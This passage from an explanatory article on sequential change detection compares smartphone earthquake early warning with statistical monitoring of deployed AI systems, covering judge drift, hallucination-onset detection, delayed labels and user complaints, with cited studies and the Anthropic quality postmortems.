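The remaining 1% in the last column, about 117,000 people, could have received the alert 7 to 18 seconds after moderate shaking had begun. The system's highest magnitude estimate, 6.04, was only slightly too low, but it made the area for "Take Action" alerts too small to cover the people on land who needed them. Most of those people received a "Be Aware" alert. That was useful at 12:49 in the afternoon, but Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that it would have woken few of them at night.

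The 99% precision depends on how far the weak shaking reached, which is hard to determine. Mousavi and colleagues combined maps of estimated intensity with public reports, including a survey that Google shows to people who search for information about an earthquake. About 97% of the 240,000 respondents had felt the earthquake. People who felt nothing are less likely to search, so the survey probably enlarges the area that counts as shaken, and alerts sent to its outer edge then count as correct.

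Users also had a less favourable experience than the 90% suggests. Among 67,056 people who answered a survey attached to the alert, 50.5% said the alert came before the shaking, 26.9% during it and 22.6% afterwards. Most respondents within 50 kilometres of the epicentre received it too late. Respondents chose to take part, and people near an epicentre may be more likely to answer, so 50.5% isn't a fair estimate for the whole region. Long warnings mostly go to people far from the epicentre, where the shaking is weak. The median warning of 56 seconds is for everyone who received a timely alert, including people hundreds of kilometres away.

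The system sent no alert for two aftershocks because it underestimated their magnitudes, and it failed to recognise a third as a separate event. The first aftershock came about two minutes after the main earthquake. Turkish and European agencies put its magnitude between 4.7 and 5.9, but Google's system estimated 4.13, below the minimum for an alert. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that people were handling their phones after the first alert, so fewer phones were still enough to detect the aftershock. Lingering shaking from the main earthquake also obscured the aftershock's waves. If Mousavi and colleagues are right about the phones, alerts can cause missed detections as well as false ones.

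Mousavi and colleagues call the earthquake a "sweet spot" for early warning because it was large enough for widespread alerts and small enough for the system to estimate its size quickly. They acknowledge the selection bias in studying one event that the system handled very well.

### Venezuela, June 2026

Two powerful earthquakes struck Venezuela in June 2026, and Google's system sent alerts before the shaking arrived. The evidence comes from *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives*, an interview by Harvard's Department of Earth and Planetary Sciences with Mostafa Mousavi, who works there and on the system for Google. He describes hundreds of videos and thousands of grateful comments on social media. In some videos, the shaking starts 20 or 30 seconds after the alert.

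The videos show that some people received a useful warning, but they can't show what share did, because people who received no alert had no such moment to film. Mousavi mentions estimates of the warning times but gives no figures, and the interview contains no count of missed or late alerts. Comparing the two events would require a population-weighted analysis like the one for Marmara.

### Which classical assumptions held

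The assumption that held best was that the distribution of reports in quiet periods is known, but even this was only roughly true. False alarms came close to the planned rate in Italy but were four times as frequent as planned in Chile. Reports arrived promptly enough on most days, but not after the 2023 earthquake, when the Earthquake Network's servers were overloaded.

Every false alarm described above with a reported cause came from a single event that moved many phones, such as thunder or a notification, so the phones' triggers were not independent.

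The assumption that the event reaches all sensors together also failed. The order in which the wave reaches the phones helps distinguish an earthquake from thunder, and a model that assumed simultaneous arrival would discard that information. The assumption of fixed membership failed every day as the number of active phones changed. Dividing by that number handled these ordinary changes, provided that the threshold changed too, but no formula could make up for the lack of users before the first Ridgecrest earthquake.

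The most serious remaining problem is that there are few past examples of very large earthquakes to learn from. The system can now detect the start of an earthquake relatively quickly, but the worst failures came from misjudging its size.

Classical theory also usually ends at the alarm, so it doesn't consider how the alarm affects the sensors. Here the sensors are phones, and their owners pick them up when the alarm arrives. That movement can look like a new earthquake or hide a real one, so operators have to design for it, for example by ignoring triggers for a short time after an alert or by scoring phones that stop reporting.

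None of the false alarms with a known cause was deliberate, so neither system has been tested against dishonest reports in the field. A Byzantine attack would be a much harder test than false reports triggered by thunder.

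## Monitoring deployed AI systems

National catalogues eventually showed whether each smartphone alert corresponded to a real earthquake. A company that runs a chatbot has no comparable record, so a person or program has to judge whether an answer was good, and that judge can change just as the chatbot can.

### Sensors and events

The cheapest sensors to run are scores that software computes from every answer, such as the probability the model assigned to its own words. An AI judge, a second language model that grades the answers, costs more but can assess accuracy or tone. People can also label a sample of the answers, usually some time later. Users report problems too, but only those that bother them enough to complain.

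The event to detect may be a general decline in quality, a new type of error that barely moves the average, or a supplier's unannounced update to a model inside the product. Sometimes the model stays the same and its users change. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, calls a change in the relation between inputs and right answers real drift, and a change in only the mix of inputs virtual drift. If users start asking harder questions, the error rate rises even though the model is as good as before. In Oda's simulations, retraining after a purely virtual change used 2,000 labels and improved accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

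*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the statistics library glide, simulates a common arrangement. Each week an AI judge checks 100 conversations for hallucinations (statements the model made up), and people review 20 of those conversations. The judge overstates the hallucination rate by ten percentage points, so the software uses the reviewed conversations to estimate and correct this error. The true rate is 28%, and the team wants an alarm if it passes 30%.

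A week's rate estimated from twenty reviews alone has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Adding the judge's scores can reduce that to about 8 at best, which is still much larger than the two-point gap that matters. A team that computes a new confidence interval every week gets false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50. A monitor whose error bound covers all checks combined raises none, although the tutorial's bound permits up to a 30% chance of at least one.

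In a second run, the rate climbs from 28% to 63% between weeks 16 and 45. The monitor raises the alarm in week 38, when the rate has reached about 55%. The alarm is late partly because the monitor tests the average since week 1, which is still only about 36%. As in Wald's test without a reset, the early weeks with a low rate dilute the later evidence.

### Catching a hallucination as it starts

A single answer is also a stream, because a language model produces it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) treats the first made-up token as the change point and counts the tokens that reach the reader before the alarm. The test data are 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which annotators marked hallucinated passages. Of these answers, 943 contain at least one such passage, and the passages average only 11 tokens.

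Software computes 33 numbers for each token, including the probability the model gave it and a check against the source text. Itkin estimates that together they carry 3.5 units of information per token, eleven times as much as the example's yes-or-no sensor. For an ARL of 100 tokens, Lorden's bound on the delay is ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens, but Itkin's detectors took much longer.

| Detector, at an ARL of 100 tokens | Mean delay when it catches the start | Share of starts caught |
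|---|---|---|
| Linear score, each token by itself | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear score, each token by itself | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, fixed threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The recurrent network, which carries a memory from token to token, is the fastest, with an average delay of 11 to 13 tokens, but that average covers only the 24% to 30% of cases it catches. If a miss counts as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, these detectors average 56 to 66 tokens. Most of the gain over the linear score comes from scoring each token better, and adding up evidence over tokens saves only about 4.5 tokens.

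An average answer has about 120 tokens, so an ARL of 100 allows more than one false alarm per faultless answer. To flag only 1% of faultless answers, the operator needs an ARL of about 12,000. This raises Lorden's bound on the delay to just 2.7 tokens, but that assumes the detector collects 3.5 units per token. Itkin found that the network's score collects only 0.78 units per token. At that rate the simple formula gives a delay of 12 tokens, longer than the average hallucinated passage.

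Most of the loss comes from reducing 33 numbers to one score. The numbers scatter differently during a hallucination, but a CUSUM on a single score mainly detects a change in its average. Itkin tried adding a feature that measures how far five fresh answers to the same question contradict the original. The feature provided 0.83 more units of information per token but did not improve detection. The bound is rough because it treats neighbouring tokens as independent. A different estimate of the information, 2.8 units, changes the bound to 1.6 tokens.

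### Letting the monitor choose what to look for

Itkin's detectors look for one known kind of error, but operators usually can't predict which kind will come next. A monitor that looks for every possible change is slow to detect any particular one. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues have the monitor estimate the change from incoming data and bet on that estimate. Their method extends the e-detectors described earlier to text and images.

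Before each new item, the monitor picks a score f that it expects to be higher after the change, using past items only. It then multiplies the evidence by

1 + λ × (f(new item) − average of f over a calibration set)

where the calibration set is a sample of items from before monitoring began. In one experiment, restaurant reviews start to mention ambiance more often, in 88% of cases instead of 52%. Suppose f is 1 for reviews that mention it and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. A mention multiplies the evidence by 1.24 and any other review by 0.74. These factors average 1 before the change and 1.18 after it. A detector with the right question from the start would get 0.30 units of information per review, almost the same as the example's sensor.

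The false-alarm guarantee is exact only in the limit of a large calibration set. With 30 reviews, the average of f has a standard error of 9 points. If the average came out 9 points too low and the monitor kept using the same question, the factor would average 1.045 in quiet times, and the evidence would grow without any event, as with a badly learned likelihood ratio. In simulations, however, Zhou and colleagues found that 30 items were enough to keep the ARL at or above its target. The monitor keeps changing its question while nothing is happening, which may help by limiting how long one low average inflates the evidence.

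In tests on reviews, bird photographs and real clinical notes, monitors that learn what to look for generally detected changes faster than monitors that use a fixed measure, at the same nominal average run length (ARL). On the reviews, the fastest adaptive monitor asked a language model to propose yes-or-no questions and soon arrived at one about ambiance. It was faster even than a fixed monitor designed to look for ambiance, because that monitor relied on a few sentences about ambiance, which were a poor basis for judging real reviews.

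The clinical notes came from the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI scribe drafts notes and doctors edit them. Zhou and colleagues drew notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update in the rheumatology department. Here, monitors that compared whole texts numerically detected the change sooner than the question-based monitor, probably because the update changed the drafts in many ways at once. The questions were more useful for finding out what had changed. After the update, doctors were less likely to restructure the drafts or delete irrelevant material, and many rheumatologists said that the notes had improved. The alarm was correct, but the change was for the better, so a monitor that detects any change needs someone to decide whether the change is bad.

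### Replacing the model without losing the guarantee

In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) monitor a question-answering system for harmful changes only. Several sites hold private documents. For each question, every site scores a list of candidate answers against its own documents, and a hub combines the scores and returns a set of plausible answers. A miss is a set that omits the correct answer. The system's operator may replace the model, the documents or the scoring rule at any time.

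The operator uses questions with known answers to set the cut-off for the returned set and to calculate an upper limit on the miss rate, called the allowance. With 100 such questions and a target of 10% misses, the allowance is 17.5%. Each allowance has a small chance of being too low. If the operator accepted a 5% chance at each of 100 replacements, at least one allowance would almost certainly be too low (99.4%). Dubey and Huo therefore set one limit on the total chance of error across all replacements, including attempts that the operator discards. The operator must also choose the new configuration before drawing fresh questions to calibrate it, and must fix the allowance and the bet before each user's question arrives.

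A single evidence score then runs through every replacement:

E = previous E × (1 + λ × (miss − allowance))

where "miss" is 1 or 0. With an allowance of 17.5% and λ = 2, a miss multiplies E by 2.65 and a success by 0.65. The total false-alarm budget is 5%, with half for wrong allowances and half for chance runs of misses, so the alarm sounds when E reaches 1/0.025 = 40. From a starting value of 1, four misses in a row are enough.

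A small open model, Qwen2.5, answered multiple-choice questions in simulated deployments, some of which switched to a single subject after 500 questions. A switch counted as harmful if a separate audit found that it pushed the miss rate above the allowance. The monitor raised the alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 deployments with a harmful switch and in none of the 222 with a harmless switch or no switch. The deployments drew on the same pools of questions, so they are not independent trials. Smaller excesses are harder to detect. In synthetic data where the miss rate rose from 10%, the allowance, to 12.3%, the default monitor raised the alarm within 5,000 questions in 76% of runs.

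Dubey and Huo also replaced the model with a smaller one. Misses averaged 9.9% with fresh calibration and 16.4% with the old model's calibration. The second rate is above the 10% target but below the 17.5% allowance, so the alarm would usually not sound. More calibration questions would narrow the gap between the target and the allowance.

The monitor keeps one score through all the replacements because restarting at each one would discard evidence that something is wrong. CUSUM does reset, but its resets discard evidence that nothing is wrong. With a replacement every 100 questions and misses four points above the allowance, the continuous monitor detected the problem in 99.9% of runs, while two monitors that restarted under a shared budget detected it in 0.6% and 4.5%. The default version spreads its bets over many possible starting times so that it doesn't become slow to respond after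 long quiet periods.

The method needs a correct answer for every question it bets on. Multiple-choice tests include these answers, but in most products an AI judge has to supply them.

### When the judge changes

A judge that grades every answer is still a single sensor. A change in the judge affects all its reports at once, like the faulty link behind the false ShakeAlert warning. If the supplier updates the judge without notice, the product's scores may fall even though the product hasn't changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether the judge or the product has changed.

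Before monitoring starts, the operator sets aside a fixed set of answers, called anchors, that people have already scored. While the product runs, the current judge regularly rescores one of these anchors. The anchors and their human scores never change, so a persistent shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge. One set of e-processes, the running form of e-values, tracks this gap, and a separate set tracks the product's scores.

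In Li's main experiment, people had scored the answers on five criteria. The judge might become harsher or more lenient on each, so the test made ten bets. To keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 10%, a bet had to multiply its evidence by 100 (10 × 1/0.1) before it could raise an alarm. The test used 200 anchors, with one anchor score for every five product answers. Each stream had 1,200 answers, and the change came after 300. Li ran 60 streams on answers from an AI assistant and 60 on summaries of online posts.

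The real change was a switch between versions of Google's Gemini model, which made the judge more lenient by up to seven points out of a hundred. Li compared the anchored monitor with two alternatives on the same anchor scores. The rolling test, which Li describes as the industry default, compares recent scores with the baseline after every new score, with a 5% error rate each time. The Page–Hinkley test is related to CUSUM, and Li set its threshold using 60 extra streams without a change.

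| Method | False alarms without any change: assistant answers | Same: summaries | Update detected: assistant answers | Same: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling test | 75% | 67% | 73% | 83% |
| Page–Hinkley, calibrated | 8% | 3% | 8% | 40% |
| Anchored e-process | 3% | 3% | 97% | 83% |

The rolling test had respectable detection rates, but it raised an alarm on every stream that contained the update, and the alarm came before the update in 16 of the 60 assistant streams and 10 of the 60 summary streams. The calibrated test missed the update in most runs on assistant answers. It detected the update in 8% of them, no more often than it raised alarms when nothing had changed. On the assistant data, the anchored monitor needed about 500 answers after the update, or 100 anchor scores, to detect it.

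A lenient judge is dangerous because it hides a decline. Li's product monitor starts counting evidence only when scores drop by more than five points. The update raised helpfulness scores by 6.4 points, so helpfulness would have to fall by more than 11 points before the monitor started counting.

A harsher judge causes false alarms about the product. Li's rule attributes the change to the judge if the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the product monitor or within a set number of answers after it, and otherwise to the product. To test this, Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores by 4 to 15 points on assistant answers and by 10 to 23 on summaries. With a waiting period of 50 answers, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 assistant runs. With 300 answers, it did so in 10 assistant runs and no summary runs. The longer wait delays the verdict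 when the product really has got worse.

The method fails when there are too few anchors. With 50 anchors and one anchor score per 20 answers, Li found that the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs where a simulated change had affected only the judge. In the main set-up, a cheap judge grades every answer and the strong judge grades 30% of answers plus the anchors, which costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge grade every answer. This set-up detected a real decline in the product in 41 of 60 assistant runs and 56 of 60 summary runs.

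The decline in those runs affected one criterion on one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline of this kind at any budget Li tried, so Li's version keeps a separate score for each combination of topic and criterion. For the assistant data that means 30 scores, which adds ln 30 = 3.4 units to the evidence needed, much as watching many regions does. The anchors, however, are pooled across topics, so a judge that changes only on programming questions, for example, can go undetected. If the judge and product change together, the rule reports only the judge's change, and the operator has to re-establish the baseline before trusting the product scores again. Human standards also change, so an old anchor may reflect a standard that nobody applies any longer.

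### Labels that arrive late

Human labels avoid the problem of a drifting judge, but they often arrive too late to replace the judge. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes the delays in several industries. Banks learn that a card payment was fraudulent days or weeks later, when the customer reports it. In insurance and medicine, the outcome may not be known for months or years.

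Oda measured how late labels delay detection. With prompt labels, the method detected a change in the correct answers after 1,300 samples. It took 2,300 samples when the labels came 1,000 samples late, and 3,300 when they came 2,000 late. Late labels did not delay detection of a change in the inputs alone, because that requires no labels.

That suggests watching the inputs while waiting. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, with simulated waits of 30 to 180 days, using a monitor that tracked the inputs and the model's scores and uncertainty. The monitor detected every change that altered the inputs. When the inputs looked the same as before but different payments were fraudulent, it never detected the change. Fraudsters aim for this by making their payments resemble ordinary ones. More generally, the delay grows in inverse proportion to the information per report, so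 over any finite monitoring period, a small enough deliberate shift is undetectable.

Late labels can also be misleading when the delay depends on the answer, as with the sensor that sent its 1s at once and its 0s in a bundle. Customers report fraud when they spot it, but a bank must wait some time without a complaint before it can assume that a payment was honest, so the first labels for any week's payments are mostly frauds. Dubey and Huo's guarantee for late labels requires that the delay not depend on whether the answer was a miss. An operator can meet this requirement by holding every label for the same fixed period, but then all of them are as late as the slowest.

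### Complaints as evidence

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problem to three faults in the systems that serve the models. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers with the wrong configuration. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change made the routing error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

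The early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual ones. Later complaints were contradictory, because some users got bad answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become frequent and persistent. It has since promised more sensitive evaluations that run continuously on the live systems.

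The total number of complaints was a weak signal, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 1% of normal requests and 10% of misrouted ones lead to a complaint (both rates are invented). If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, complaints rise by only 7%. At an ARL of 10,000 complaints, the Brownian formula gives a detection delay of roughly 900 complaints. Misrouted requests, however, account for 7.5% of complaints, more than nine times their share of traffic. A detector that tracks their share of complaints needs only about 60 complaints. This detector requires a record of which server handled each request, and someone has to think of comparing servers. Tracking 1,000 such groupings at once would add about 70 complaints to the delay.

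Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, build a sequential test on the same comparison. For each group of people, they test whether its share of the reports exceeds β times its share of everyone who uses the system. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, so the limit is 20% of reports. With a bet of size 1, a report from the group multiplies the evidence by 1.8 and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. Ville's inequality again bounds the chance of a false alarm, and a threshold of 290 keeps the chance of ever wrongly flagging any of 29 groups to at most 10%. If half the reports come from the group, the evidence passes that threshold after about 31 reports on average.

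The betting test was run retrospectively on real US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid vaccination, split into 29 groups by age and sex. With β = 2, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Both groups turned out to have an elevated risk. But myocarditis had been chosen for testing after published case reports raised suspicion. Screening 1,000 possible side effects in the same way would more than double the evidence needed.

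The test compares shares of reports, so it still works if everyone becomes more inclined to report. It can't detect a harm that affects every group alike, and it assumes a limit on how much any group over-reports. If a group is at most 25% more likely than average to report the same harm, and its share of reports is 1.75 times as large as expected, its risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The 25% limit can't be estimated from the reports alone, so it has to come from another source.

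Reviewing complaints one at a time can miss problems that only show up across many of them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many reporting systems deal with each case separately and never look for patterns. Laws can have the same gap. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents up. One of the paper's test cases concerns the roughly 500,000 people a week whose conversations with ChatGPT show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, where no single conversation would cross a reporting threshold.

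### Reporters who come and go

The statistical guarantees for complaints rest on a stable crowd of reporters, and real crowds change for reasons that include the fault itself.

The simplest problem is growth in the number of users. Suppose a service gets 100 complaints a day and runs a CUSUM designed to detect a rise to 120. Its score tends to climb whenever the daily rate is above about 110, so a 10% increase in users is enough to cause a false alarm eventually. An operator who knows the number of active users can correct for this by dividing by it, as with phones, but public databases of AI incidents usually lack that number. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore estimates the trend in harm separately from the trend in exposure, or how much people use the systems. It adds that databases built from news stories capture a fraction of the harms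 and favour dramatic events reported in English.

Departures can hide a fault. Suppose 1,000 users each have a 2% chance of complaining on a given day, so about 20 complaints are expected. If the answers get worse and that chance doubles, the expected count rises to 40. If the bad answers also drive away 3% of the remaining users each day, only about half are left after 23 days, and the expected count is back to about 20 with the fault still there. The rate per active user would still be 4%, provided that those who left were typical. In Anthropic's case they probably would not have been. Its routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to get the same server again. The users with the worst experience had the most reason to leave, and those who stayed had the least to report. The silence of the users who left is therefore informative, like that of a phone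 whose owner has picked it up during an earthquake.

Sticky routing also means that ten complaints from one user are closer to one report than to ten. A thousand complaints from people who have read the same angry post are also closer to one report than to a thousand, and a campaign can get thousands of new people to complain in an afternoon. If a post doubles the number of complaints about once in 1,000 days when there is no fault, the earlier limit for a common cause applies, and a single day's surge can supply at most ln 1,000 = 6.9 units of evidence.

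New users can also cause false alarms in the test of Dai and colleagues, because it treats each group's share of users as known. Suppose a group has grown from 1% to 3% of users, but the operator still uses the old figure. If its members complain at an ordinary rate, the group will account for about three times its expected share of complaints. With β = 2, the test will flag the group even though nobody has been harmed.

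In spring 2026 Claude users complained again, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product and finds that the underlying interface to the model was unaffected. According to the trade site LeadDev, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March, and on 26 March a bug began to discard the model's earlier reasoning during a session. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words, which it withdrew four days later. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users reported very different symptoms depending on when they used the tool and for what.

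A test for a single change point fits that history badly because the complaints concerned three events that started on different dates. Splitting the complaints by feature and software version would have helped separate the events, but each group would have had fewer reports.
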